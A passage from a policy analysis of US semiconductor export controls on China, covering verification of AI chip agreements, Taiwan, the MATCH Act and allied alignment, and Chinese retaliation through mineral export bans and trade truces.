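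### Agreements and verification

An international agreement could limit how powerful AI becomes, and chips are one of the few things inspectors could count. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares advanced chips to the material for nuclear weapons and says governments should track them similarly. A 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers superhuman AI an extreme danger, would go much further by capping the size of training runs, moving all but small groups of AI chips into monitored facilities, and monitoring the factories that make new ones.

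Such monitoring is easier while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Inspectors could compare TSMC's deliveries with the chips they found in data centres. China's production is much harder to check from outside, as the wide range of estimates for 2025 shows.

Production controls also make an agreement easier to verify, because China would have fewer chips to hide. If inspectors missed 10% of China's expected 2026 output, they would miss about 110,000 H100-equivalents, or 40% of the largest AI data centre operating in late 2025 by McGuire's count. If China made half as many chips and inspectors missed the same share, they would miss 55,000. The advantage is greatest if governments sign the agreement before China has many more factories. Inspectors inside SMIC's plants could reduce the error much more than export controls could, but only if Beijing let them in.

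Pressure could make Beijing less willing to agree to limits on AI chips. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China objected to countries using technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. In 2025, it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, with an emphasis on sharing the technology with developing countries. To Beijing, an agreement that freezes the number of chips while the United States has 20 times as many would look like a way to make American dominance permanent.

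China has nevertheless agreed to at least one limit on AI since the controls began. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. So the controls don't rule out all cooperation, but this promise didn't require either side to give up chips or accept inspections.

Arms control offers precedents for both equal and unequal agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly comparable. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Mallaby suggests as a possible model for AI, was unequal. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons, while most others gave them up in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology. A similar bargain for AI might offer China chips for civilian use in exchange for inspections. Washington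 could include relief from export controls, but after the reversals over the H20, it would be difficult to convince Beijing that the relief would last.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also describe a more dangerous response, in which a government sabotages a rival's AI project because it expects the project to give the rival lasting dominance. If they are right, a very large American lead could be less safe than a moderate one, unless Washington could convince Beijing that it would not use the lead to threaten China's government.

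### Taiwan

Export controls may also affect whether China attacks Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. According to the "silicon shield" argument, dependence on TSMC restrains Beijing. An invasion would probably stop TSMC's factories even if they survived the fighting, because they need constant supplies and servicing from abroad. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made this point in 2022, though TSMC has an interest in discouraging an attack.

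The opposing argument is that the controls have weakened the shield. They bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers, so China would lose less if TSMC's factories closed, while the United States would lose most of its supply of these chips. China might then soon produce more new AI computing power than the United States.

There is some evidence that China depends less on TSMC than it used to. Chinese customers provided about a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2019 and about a tenth in 2024, after TSMC had lost Huawei as a customer. But Chinese companies still need TSMC. Xiaomi and Oppo, for example, get their phone processors from it, and SMIC would struggle to make replacements.

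It is much harder to show that this dependence affects Beijing's decisions. China has claimed Taiwan since 1949, long before the island made chips. Chinese military flights near Taiwan became much more frequent in September 2020, when TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei, but a senior American official's visit to Taipei that month is a more obvious explanation.

AI chips also look minor next to the total cost of a war. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would reduce China's economic output by almost 17% in the first year, or roughly $3 trillion. Jensen Huang put China's AI chip market at $50 billion in 2025, less than 2% of that loss. Cutting China off from TSMC's AI chips therefore only slightly reduces what it would lose by attacking, unless its leaders think AI will decide which country is more powerful.

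Controls on chipmaking machines and controls on TSMC's sales have opposite effects on how much China would lose in a war over Taiwan. Without advanced machines, China needs TSMC for longer, so a war should hurt it more. If Chinese companies can't buy TSMC's chips, they have less to lose. A government worried mainly about Taiwan could therefore restrict the machines but let TSMC sell more to China, though this would give China more computing power.

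Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building more chip factories in the United States so that American AI would not depend on Taiwan. This would reduce what China could gain by destroying TSMC's factories, but many Taiwanese worry that it would also give the United States less reason to defend the island.

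## Getting allies to apply the same controls

Controls on chipmaking machines can delay China only if no other country sells it a good substitute. The United States cannot ensure that alone, because Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the machines that SMIC and CXMT need.

### When another country fills the gap

Suppose China buys 100 machines of one type every year: 50 from an American maker, 30 from a Japanese maker and 20 from a Dutch maker. The United States then bans the American maker from selling to China. The other two can increase their combined sales to China from 50 machines to 70 in the first year and, after expanding their factories, to 100 by the third.

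| Countries that ban sales | Machines China gets in year 1 | Machines China gets in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| United States | 70 | 100 |
| United States and Japan | 28 | 40 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

If only the United States acts, China gets 30% fewer machines in the first year, but by the third year its supply has fully recovered and the American company has lost half of the Chinese market. Japan's decision affects more than the 30 machines it originally supplied, because by the third year a Japanese ban keeps 60 out of China. The Dutch maker doubles its sales if its government stays out, so the last country to join gives up the most sales.

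Real substitutes are rarely this good, because a factory has to adjust its process to a new machine, which may also be slower or less precise. After the 2007 American rule that Liu and colleagues studied, other countries replaced only part of the lost American sales.

The number of governments that have to cooperate depends on the machine:

| Machine or part | Main makers outside China | Where they are based |
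|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Optics for ASML's machines | Zeiss | Germany |
| Light sources for DUV machines | Cymer, Gigaphoton | United States, Japan |
| Coating wafers with light-sensitive chemicals | Tokyo Electron, Screen | Japan |
| Etching | Lam, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
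| Atomic layer deposition | ASM, Tokyo Electron, Lam | Netherlands, Japan, United States |
| Ion implantation | Applied Materials, Axcelis, Sumitomo | United States, Japan |
| Measurement and inspection | KLA, Hitachi High-Tech, Camtek | United States, Japan, Israel |
| Bonding wafers | EV Group, SUSS MicroTec | Austria, Germany |

Only EUV machines, coating machines and Zeiss's optics each come from a single country, and none of them comes from the United States. A ban on most other chipmaking equipment needs the cooperation of at least the United States and Japan.

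### The 2023 agreement and its gaps

The United States restricted its own companies in October 2022 and then tried to persuade its allies to follow. In January 2023, it reached an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan. The three governments never published the terms, and each wrote its own rules.

In March 2023, the Dutch government told parliament that national and international security required wider controls on chipmaking machines, and it planned to propose them internationally. But the main forum for such proposals, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus and includes Russia, so the allies have relied mostly on national control lists.

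| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the main rules | October 2022 | September 2023 | July 2023 |
| Machines | More than three dozen types banned for all of China, and many more for advanced factories | Better immersion machines and some deposition machines, with older immersion machines added in 2024 and some measurement machines in 2025 | 23 types, mostly for deposition, lithography, etching and cleaning |
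| Destinations | Mainly China and a few other countries | Any country outside the EU | Any country, with simpler licences for about 40 partners |
| Named buyers | Long Entity List | No comparable list | No list as broad |
| Servicing advanced Chinese factories | Needs a licence | Largely allowed | Largely allowed |

Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules single out China. The Dutch government describes its policy as country-neutral, aimed at security risks, and meant to disrupt the market as little as possible. Dutch officials can therefore block the export of an immersion machine to one Chinese factory and approve the same model for another.

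The largest remaining difference between American and allied controls is servicing. American companies are not allowed to maintain machines in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron still maintain machines there, including some they can no longer sell to those factories.

The allies' rules on components also differ. American rules restrict parts for Chinese equipment makers, but Aishengna gets many critical components for its immersion machines from Japan. If Japan tightened its rules on parts, it could probably slow China's effort to build its own lithography machines more than the United States could.

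### Germany's parts and South Korea's factories

Germany's main role is to supply ASML with optics from Zeiss and, for EUV machines, lasers from Trumpf. ASML assembles the machines in the Netherlands, so the Dutch government decides where they can be exported. Germany's own export rules matter more if a Chinese company tries to buy lenses directly.

Allies also matter for packaging. Germany's SUSS MicroTec sells China wafer-bonding machines that are not under export controls, and its only major rival is Austrian. EU governments make their own licensing decisions, so expanding the Dutch control list would not stop either company from selling to China.

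South Korea, the largest source of HBM, never adopted an HBM ban of its own, but the American rule of December 2024 applies directly to Samsung and SK Hynix because they use American technology. Both companies could afford to comply, since American chip designers buy nearly all the HBM they can get.

Controls on machines are a bigger problem for South Korea because its companies own large factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. These factories need American machines and spare parts. In 2023, Washington gave them open-ended permission to import both, but at the end of 2025 it replaced this with annual licences. The companies now have to apply every year to keep their factories supplied, which gives Washington considerable influence over them.

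### What the MATCH Act would ban

The MATCH Act would set a deadline for allies to apply the same controls, rather than relying on voluntary agreement. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, its sponsors want to stop Chinese companies from buying through front companies and subsidiaries, and to stop allied companies from selling and servicing what American companies cannot.

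The version introduced in the House of the U.S. Congress in April 2026 has two main sets of restrictions. One bans certain machines and their components from all of China, as well as from Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. It covers:

- all immersion DUV machines, however accurate they are
- machines that etch or fill through-silicon vias
- machines for etching at very low temperatures and for depositing cobalt
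- everything that already needs an American licence for any destination in China
- any other machine or component that China cannot make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's

The ban on via equipment would affect HBM in particular, because CXMT can still buy such machines from Japan.

The other set of restrictions would bar suppliers from selling or servicing anything that Washington can bring under its export rules at advanced Chinese factories, or at any factory of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or Hua Hong. The same would apply to Chinese equipment makers and to companies with joint ventures or research agreements with any of these firms. Because the bill also covers SMIC's 28 nm lines, SMIC could not get around the ban by ordering a machine for them.

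The bill defines servicing broadly to include repairs, spare-part installation, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether in the factory or remotely.

The bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China from the country-wide ban, as long as their owners keep running them. Samsung and SK Hynix could therefore keep supplying their current factories, but new ones would not be exempt.

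### The 150 days

The House bill sets this timetable, counted from the day it becomes law:

| Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | American officials start asking allies to adopt the same controls |
| Day 60 | They give Congress a list of the machines and factories covered |
| Day 90 | They tell Congress which allies have not yet aligned |
| Day 150 | They certify that all supplier countries have aligned, or list those that have not |
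| Day 240 | Latest possible deadline, if officials use a single 90-day extension |

If a country missed the deadline, the United States would have to extend its own rules to machines and components from that country, refuse licences for servicing, and ban sales to the listed factories. It could do this through the foreign direct product rule or by restricting the American parts that foreign makers need. It could lift these controls once the country adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them if the country later weakened its rules.

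An ally doesn't have to copy American law, because the bill also accepts controls and licensing policies with "the same practical effect". The Netherlands could keep its country-neutral law and refuse every licence to export an immersion machine to China. That might make alignment easier to defend at home, but the Dutch government would still give up the case-by-case decisions it wants to keep.

If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, or the end of August with the extension. Chinese companies could use those months to buy more machines, as they bought more HBM in December 2024. To get the extension, American officials would have to explain how they were preventing this, but they wouldn't have to do so for the first 150 days. ASML's production would limit the purchases, since it sold 279 DUV machines worldwide in 2025, including simpler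 types without immersion, and has other customers waiting.

### House and Senate versions

ChinaTalk describes the House bill and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) as identical in substance, differing mainly in tone. Their core is the same, but the Senate version would give a reluctant administration more leeway.

| | House, as introduced | Senate, as introduced |
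|---|---|---|
| Approach to allies | Officials assess possible incentives | Officials assess "positive incentives", and the bill calls a diplomatic agreement the best path |
| Condition for imposing American rules | Officials cannot certify that all allies have aligned | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that delay would materially harm national security |
| When a machine stops being a chokepoint | China made comparable machines in "high volume" when the act passed | China could meet 75% of demand, and advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be willing to use its machines |
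| Factories with a restricted former owner | Covered | Not covered for that reason alone |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

Under the House version, American rules take effect automatically if officials can't certify that the allies have complied. Under the Senate version, officials must first declare that diplomacy has failed. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute could say that talks were continuing, though it would then miss a legal deadline.

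The House Foreign Affairs Committee later rewrote its version around "key chokepoint" equipment and factories. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require officials to explain their methods and analysis if they decided a listed machine or factory was not a chokepoint. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that an amendment also dropped the blanket ban on low-temperature etching machines. The committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

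In June, the bill's House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, drafted an amendment that would have officials examine individual components, including optics, lasers and DUV light sources. If Congress adopted that approach, Zeiss, Trumpf and Gigaphoton could face restrictions of their own, as well as losing orders from ASML or Nikon for machines bound for China.

### In the defence bill

The sponsors attached the MATCH Act to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The act's inclusion was uncertain until the last moment. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027.

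Later that day, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text, which included the MATCH Act. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported on 9 December that the bill would go to the House Rules Committee that day and then to both chambers. A Bloomberg report summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) said Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The president would still have to sign it. The negotiated text includes pressure on allies to stop servicing machines in Chinese factories, but the negotiators may have changed other details of the April versions.

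### Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government mainly objects to the United States making rules for Dutch companies. It told parliament that every country is responsible for its own export controls and that it had raised this with both Congress and the administration. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing agreements, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met the American commerce secretary in June and went back to Washington on 9 December.

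Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state media summary of a Politico report. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said European controls work and there is "no leakage".

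That claim depends on what counts as leakage. Europe may enforce its rules well, but those rules allow sales that the US government wants to stop, such as ASML's sales to Chinese firms on American restriction lists.

ASML has a direct financial interest in defeating the bill. It calls the MATCH Act a bad idea that would speed up the development of Chinese machines, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Estimates of its possible losses vary with what they count:

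| Estimate | Amount per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Morningstar, via ABC News | €5–7 billion | Sales in China |
| IO+, October 2026 | up to $9 billion | All sales in China |
| IO+, October 2026 | $1–1.5 billion | Servicing in China |

The servicing estimate comes from IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China accounted for 33% of ASML's sales in 2025, and the company expected that share to fall to about 20% in 2026. Twenty percent of its 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion would be about €6.5 billion, which fits Morningstar's range.

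The real loss would probably be much smaller than these figures. Morningstar expects ASML to redirect most of the Chinese orders to other customers because demand for its machines is so strong. Income from servicing machines already in China is harder to replace, but it makes up only about 3–4% of the company's revenue. A ban would cost ASML more in a weaker market, when it had no other customers waiting.

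### The sponsors' replies

Supporters of the bill argue that American companies already bear these costs. FDD Action, an advocacy group, endorses the bill in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) as a way to close the gap between American and allied rules. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) says China exploits this gap to buy and maintain Dutch immersion machines.

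The fairness argument is much stronger for Tokyo Electron than for ASML. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials, so it can win orders that they have to refuse. No American company sells immersion machines, so stopping ASML's sales would not send those orders to American toolmakers. The case for including ASML therefore has to rest on slowing China's chip production.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, told a Dutch newspaper that China would eventually use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market. That is plausible, but if Chinese rivals will take ASML's market anyway, the company would rather keep earning money in China until they do. His argument is stronger if a ban would delay those rivals, which it might do by cutting off their supply of foreign components.

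According to IO+, some Dutch critics also see a double standard in Washington asking ASML to give up sales for security reasons while letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China and taking a quarter of the proceeds. The defence bill would partly address this complaint by also banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China.

### Persuasion

The best-known attempt to align export controls by agreement was CoCom, a committee of the United States and its allies that restricted trade with communist countries from 1949 to 1994. Its members had no treaty, but they agreed unanimously on common lists of goods, which each enforced under its own law. Any member could also block another's request for an exception to the strictest controls.

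CoCom lasted because its members broadly agreed that the Soviet Union threatened them, but it was weaker where they disagreed. During the Korean War, members adopted stricter rules for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain wanted to trade with China and dropped the extra restrictions in 1957. Most other members soon followed, while the United States kept its embargo. Britain's decision made it more expensive for the others to keep the restrictions, as in the example with three suppliers.

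Persuasion has also worked for chipmaking machines. The Netherlands has blocked EUV exports to China since 2019 under its own law, after heavy American pressure. Agreement on other machines was slower and less complete, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile.

### Compensation

Allies may accept controls more easily if they get something in return. After the Second World War, the United States linked aid to export controls. The Battle Act of 1951 required the president to stop aid to countries that allowed strategic exports to the Soviet bloc. It also permitted exceptions, and presidents used them instead of cutting off important allies.

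Washington could probably afford to compensate ASML for its losses. ASML keeps about half of its revenue after production costs, so losing €6 billion of sales would reduce its gross profit by roughly €3 billion a year. If ASML could redirect three-quarters of those orders to other customers, the loss would be about €750 million. Washington could offer money, factory subsidies, or guaranteed orders in a future downturn.

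Payments would not resolve the Dutch objection to American jurisdiction, however, and ASML might not want to depend on Congress for them every year. Exemptions are easier to promise. The exemption for existing foreign-owned factories in China protects Samsung and SK Hynix at no cost to the American government, but it also leaves advanced machines running there.

### Compulsion

In 1982, the United States tried to stop European companies from helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline. It extended its sanctions to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European firms using American technology. European governments ordered their companies to fulfil their contracts, and Washington withdrew the sanctions a few months later.

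ChinaTalk considers the MATCH Act less risky because the allies have had years of warning and because Europe saw the pipeline as vital to its energy supply, while the current dispute is mainly about a few companies' income. The Dutch reaction has also been milder so far. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026), the government would ask Washington not to apply the restrictions if they became law. It has not threatened to order ASML to ignore them.

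Even a government that resists American pressure may not be able to protect its companies from it. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply with them. The French oil company Total left Iran anyway, because it depended on American banks and investors. ASML depends on the United States even more directly, since its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in California. TSMC and Samsung also obeyed American rules on Huawei's chips and on HBM, although their own governments had not ordered them to do otherwise.

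Forcing allies to apply the controls works less well for servicing. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire many of their engineers in China, some through contractors. If the companies left, Chinese factories could hire the same people. Spare parts would be harder to replace, but Washington would need Dutch and Japanese customs officers to help find illegal shipments. The Dutch and Japanese governments might not prioritize that after having the rules forced on them.

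Foreign companies would also have a reason to avoid American parts, though the bill makes this very difficult. A toolmaker would have to replace its American components and find suitable chips made without American tools. ASML is unlikely to manage that in the five years the bill would be in force, but a permanent law would give it and its suppliers much longer to try.

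## Chinese retaliation and trade bargaining

Allies that tighten controls on chipmaking machines also have to consider how China might respond. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it further restricted selling and servicing the machines. Toyota told the Japanese government it was worried about losing access to critical minerals.

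### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

Gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite for aluminium. Manufacturers use it in power electronics, radar and the lasers that send data between chips in a data centre. Germanium, mostly a by-product of zinc refining, goes into optical fibre and infrared cameras.

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Some make very strong magnets, and small amounts of dysprosium or terbium keep those magnets strong when they get hot. Electric cars, missiles and the wafer stages of lithography machines need such magnets. Another rare earth, yttrium, protects the inside of etching machines.

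The approximate shares below are for 2024. The gallium figure comes from the US Geological Survey (USGS) and the rare earth figures from the International Energy Agency.

| Material and step | China's share of world output |
|---|---|
| Raw gallium | 99% |
| Refined germanium | 60% |
| Mining of rare earths for magnets | 60% |
| Refining of rare earths for magnets | 91% |
| Rare earth magnets | 94% |

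China's rare earth refining is harder to replace than its mining. The elements are so chemically similar that separating them takes hundreds of rounds of solvent extraction, and few engineers outside China have experience with this.

American companies use roughly 20 tonnes of raw gallium a year and in recent years have kept about 3 tonnes in stock, enough for about two months. When China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023, the Pentagon had a reserve of germanium but none of gallium.

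### Licences, investigations and blacklists

A Chinese company that wants to export a controlled mineral has to tell the Ministry of Commerce who will use it and for what. The ministry can approve the application, refuse it, or delay it by asking for more documents. It can therefore increase or reduce pressure without announcing a new policy, and it learns a good deal about foreign supply chains from the applications.

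China can also ban exports outright. On 3 December 2024, one day after the United States restricted HBM and 24 types of chipmaking machine, China's commerce ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials such as industrial diamond to the United States. It also threatened legal action against anyone, in any country, who passed these goods on to American buyers. Some Chinese antimony still reached the United States through other countries. Reuters found that American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply in the following months, although neither country mines much antimony.

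Other measures target companies:

- In 2023, China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from Micron, which estimated that a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue was at risk.
- Chinese regulators can block mergers between foreign companies that do business in China. Intel gave up buying the Israeli foundry Tower in 2023 because it had not received Chinese approval, and paid Tower $353 million.
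- China opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia in December 2024 and one into Qualcomm in October 2025.
- In October 2025, it blacklisted TechInsights, the research firm that had found a TSMC die in a Huawei AI processor.

The measures against Micron and TechInsights do China little harm, because it has other suppliers of memory and doesn't need TechInsights' reports. Mineral bans harm China more, because they give foreign customers a reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere.

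### From tariffs to a truce in 2025

In April 2025, China responded to new American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Its magnet exports in May were 74% lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week that month, about seven weeks after the rule began.

The two governments agreed in May to reduce tariffs, but China was still slow to license rare earth exports. The United States then restricted exports of chip design software and other goods to China. After talks in London in June, China promised to approve more rare earth exports and the United States lifted the software restriction. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the new licences for Nvidia's H20 chip to the agreement on rare earth magnets. American officials had long insisted that export controls were not negotiable, but by July they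 had lifted at least one as part of a deal with China.

On 30 September, BIS published the affiliates rule, which automatically extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed firms. This made it harder for firms such as SMIC to order through unlisted subsidiaries. WireScreen, a company that tracks Chinese corporate ownership, estimated that the rule would raise the number of restricted Chinese companies from about 1,300 to 20,000.

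China announced much broader mineral controls on 9 October. They covered five more rare earths, as well as refining technology and battery materials. Much like the American foreign direct product rule, they also applied to goods made abroad, which needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. The ministry would decide case by case on exports used to make logic chips at 14 nm or below, or the machines that make those chips. TSMC and ASML could therefore have needed Beijing's permission for some of their supplies.

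Chinese officials presented these controls as a response to American actions. The affiliates rule may have determined the timing, but a system this detailed probably took longer than nine days to prepare.

President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and then met Xi in South Korea on 30 October. In the resulting truce, the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and China suspended its October controls. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the United States also cut one set of tariffs by 10 percentage points, and China agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies. China separately suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

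Both sides mostly gave up measures that were only weeks old. China kept its April licensing requirements for seven rare earths, and the United States kept its main controls on chipmaking machines.

### Nexperia and Japan

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips for cars. Wingtech has been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the affiliates rule would have covered Nexperia too. On the day BIS published that rule, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia. It said it feared that Nexperia's chief executive was moving technology to China. Dutch court documents showed that American officials had said in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption.

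On 4 October, China stopped exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages about 70% of the chips the company makes in Europe. Within weeks, Honda had to stop production in Mexico. China allowed exports for civilian use again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order. But Nexperia's European side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the dispute between the two halves of the company continued.

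Japan's dispute with China began after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan might respond militarily to an attack on Taiwan. In January 2026, China banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces and to anyone who might strengthen them. It also opened a trade investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chip factories use to deposit thin films. China's truce with the United States did not protect Japan, which supplies many of the machines and chemicals that the United States wants its allies to restrict.

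China has sometimes pressured companies from US-allied countries for helping Washington. In October 2025, it sanctioned five American subsidiaries of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, accusing them of assisting a US trade investigation. It suspended the sanctions as part of the truce.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Brookings reports that the US trade representative said chip export controls were not a major topic. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), Beijing wanted to gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls.

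Xi went to Washington in September. On the 23rd, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce, due to end on 10 November, would run until 10 January 2027. He said the two sides had discussed "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The summit ended without major public results.

Both governments then issued the orders needed to extend the truce:

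| Measure | Suspended until | New date |
|---|---|---|
| American affiliates rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 mineral controls | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's extra 24% tariff on American goods | 10 November 2026 | two months later |
| Chinese restrictions on 27 American companies and organisations | 10 November 2026 | two months later |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

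The American date comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports the ministry's statement on the October controls, and a ministry notice dated 23 November gives the new date for gallium, germanium and antimony. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ban on selling such goods to the American military remains in force.

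China has also only suspended its tariff. The State Council's tariff commission noted that Washington intends to replace tariffs that American courts have struck down, and said China would adjust its response accordingly.

The truce has already survived one new chip control. BIS's rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Bessent leads both the Treasury and the trade talks, so the negotiators must have known about the rule. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised to protect Chinese interests. Five days later, China announced it would keep the gallium ban suspended.

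That is some evidence that not every new control leads to retaliation. But the extensions last only two months, so China could still respond soon. The defence bill containing the MATCH Act could become law shortly before the January deadlines, and its restrictions on machines and servicing would affect Chinese factories much more directly. The Shenzhen meeting produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

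### China's legal case

China filed a complaint against the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022. WTO rules generally forbid bans on exports and require members to treat their trading partners equally. China argues that the controls break both rules and that Washington uses national security as a pretext for protecting its own industry.

The United States relies on an exception that lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, and maintains that only that country can judge whether the exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed, including in a 2022 case about American steel tariffs. But the United States appealed that ruling, and the WTO's appeals body has had no members since 2020 because Washington blocks new appointments. Even if China won a case, the United States could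 appeal and leave it undecided indefinitely.

China's own export restrictions weaken its case against US chip controls. In 2014, the WTO ruled against its rare earth export quotas, which China had defended as a conservation measure, and China dropped them the next year. It now defends its mineral export controls on grounds of national security and non-proliferation, much as the United States defends its chip controls.

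Outside the WTO, China objects most strongly to American rules that apply to foreign companies. In April 2026, the State Council issued regulations allowing countermeasures against "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. The Dutch government makes a similar argument about the MATCH Act. But China's rule on foreign goods containing 0.1% Chinese rare earths would also have applied to companies outside China.

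### What retaliation costs

The minerals are cheap, but a shortage can stop production of expensive goods. The USGS estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce American economic output by $3.4 billion, mostly because of gallium. American companies used only about $10 million worth of raw gallium a year at the time. Still, $3.4 billion is only about 0.01% of the American economy.

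Restrictions on rare earths and car chips can do more damage. Honda expected the shortage of Nexperia chips to reduce its operating profit by about 150 billion yen ($1 billion). Goldman Sachs estimated that a 10% disruption in industries that depend on rare earths would reduce output by $150 billion. No comparable estimate exists for the actual cost of the 2025 restrictions. Most companies avoided long factory closures by getting licences, using stockpiles or finding other suppliers.

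### Whether to trade chip controls

Opponents of trading away export controls point out that China keeps whatever it buys while the controls are relaxed. Washington can restore a tariff in a day, but it can't take back an immersion lithography machine that will print wafers for more than a decade. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China Chip War, With Chris McGuire*, McGuire argues that advanced chips are the hardest product for China to make, so Washington would be giving up its strongest advantage. Concessions could also encourage China to threaten to restrict mineral exports again, and allies might refuse to give up sales for controls that Washington could later trade for soybean purchases.

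The events of 2025 fit this argument but do not prove it. China announced its broadest controls only three months after Washington lifted the software restriction. But Washington issued the affiliates rule in between, so China may have been responding to new pressure rather than to earlier concessions.

Supporters of a deal either see the controls as leverage that Washington should use while China still needs foreign technology, or consider the risk to mineral supplies too high. If Chatham House is right that hardware controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, the United States would lose little by relaxing them, but China should not be willing to concede much in return. Beijing's efforts to prevent new controls suggest that it values relief. But its refusal to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 suggests that offering finished chips would win less in a negotiation than offering chipmaking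 machines.

The strongest objection to trading away export controls is that a lithography machine keeps producing chips after a deal ends, whereas factories use up the gallium they get in return. This objection applies to some concessions much more than others. Suspending the affiliates rule for 14 months lets Chinese subsidiaries buy more equipment, but other controls still cover the most advanced machines. Licensing immersion machines for advanced factories would be far harder to undo. China's concessions can also have lasting value, because American companies can stockpile minerals during a truce.

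### Which dependence ends first

China's mineral bans can do harm within weeks, while most American controls on machines take years to have their full effect. The replacement dates below are rough, and those for the United States and its allies depend on continued public funding.

| Who depends on what | How soon a cutoff hurts | When substitutes could be available |
|---|---|---|
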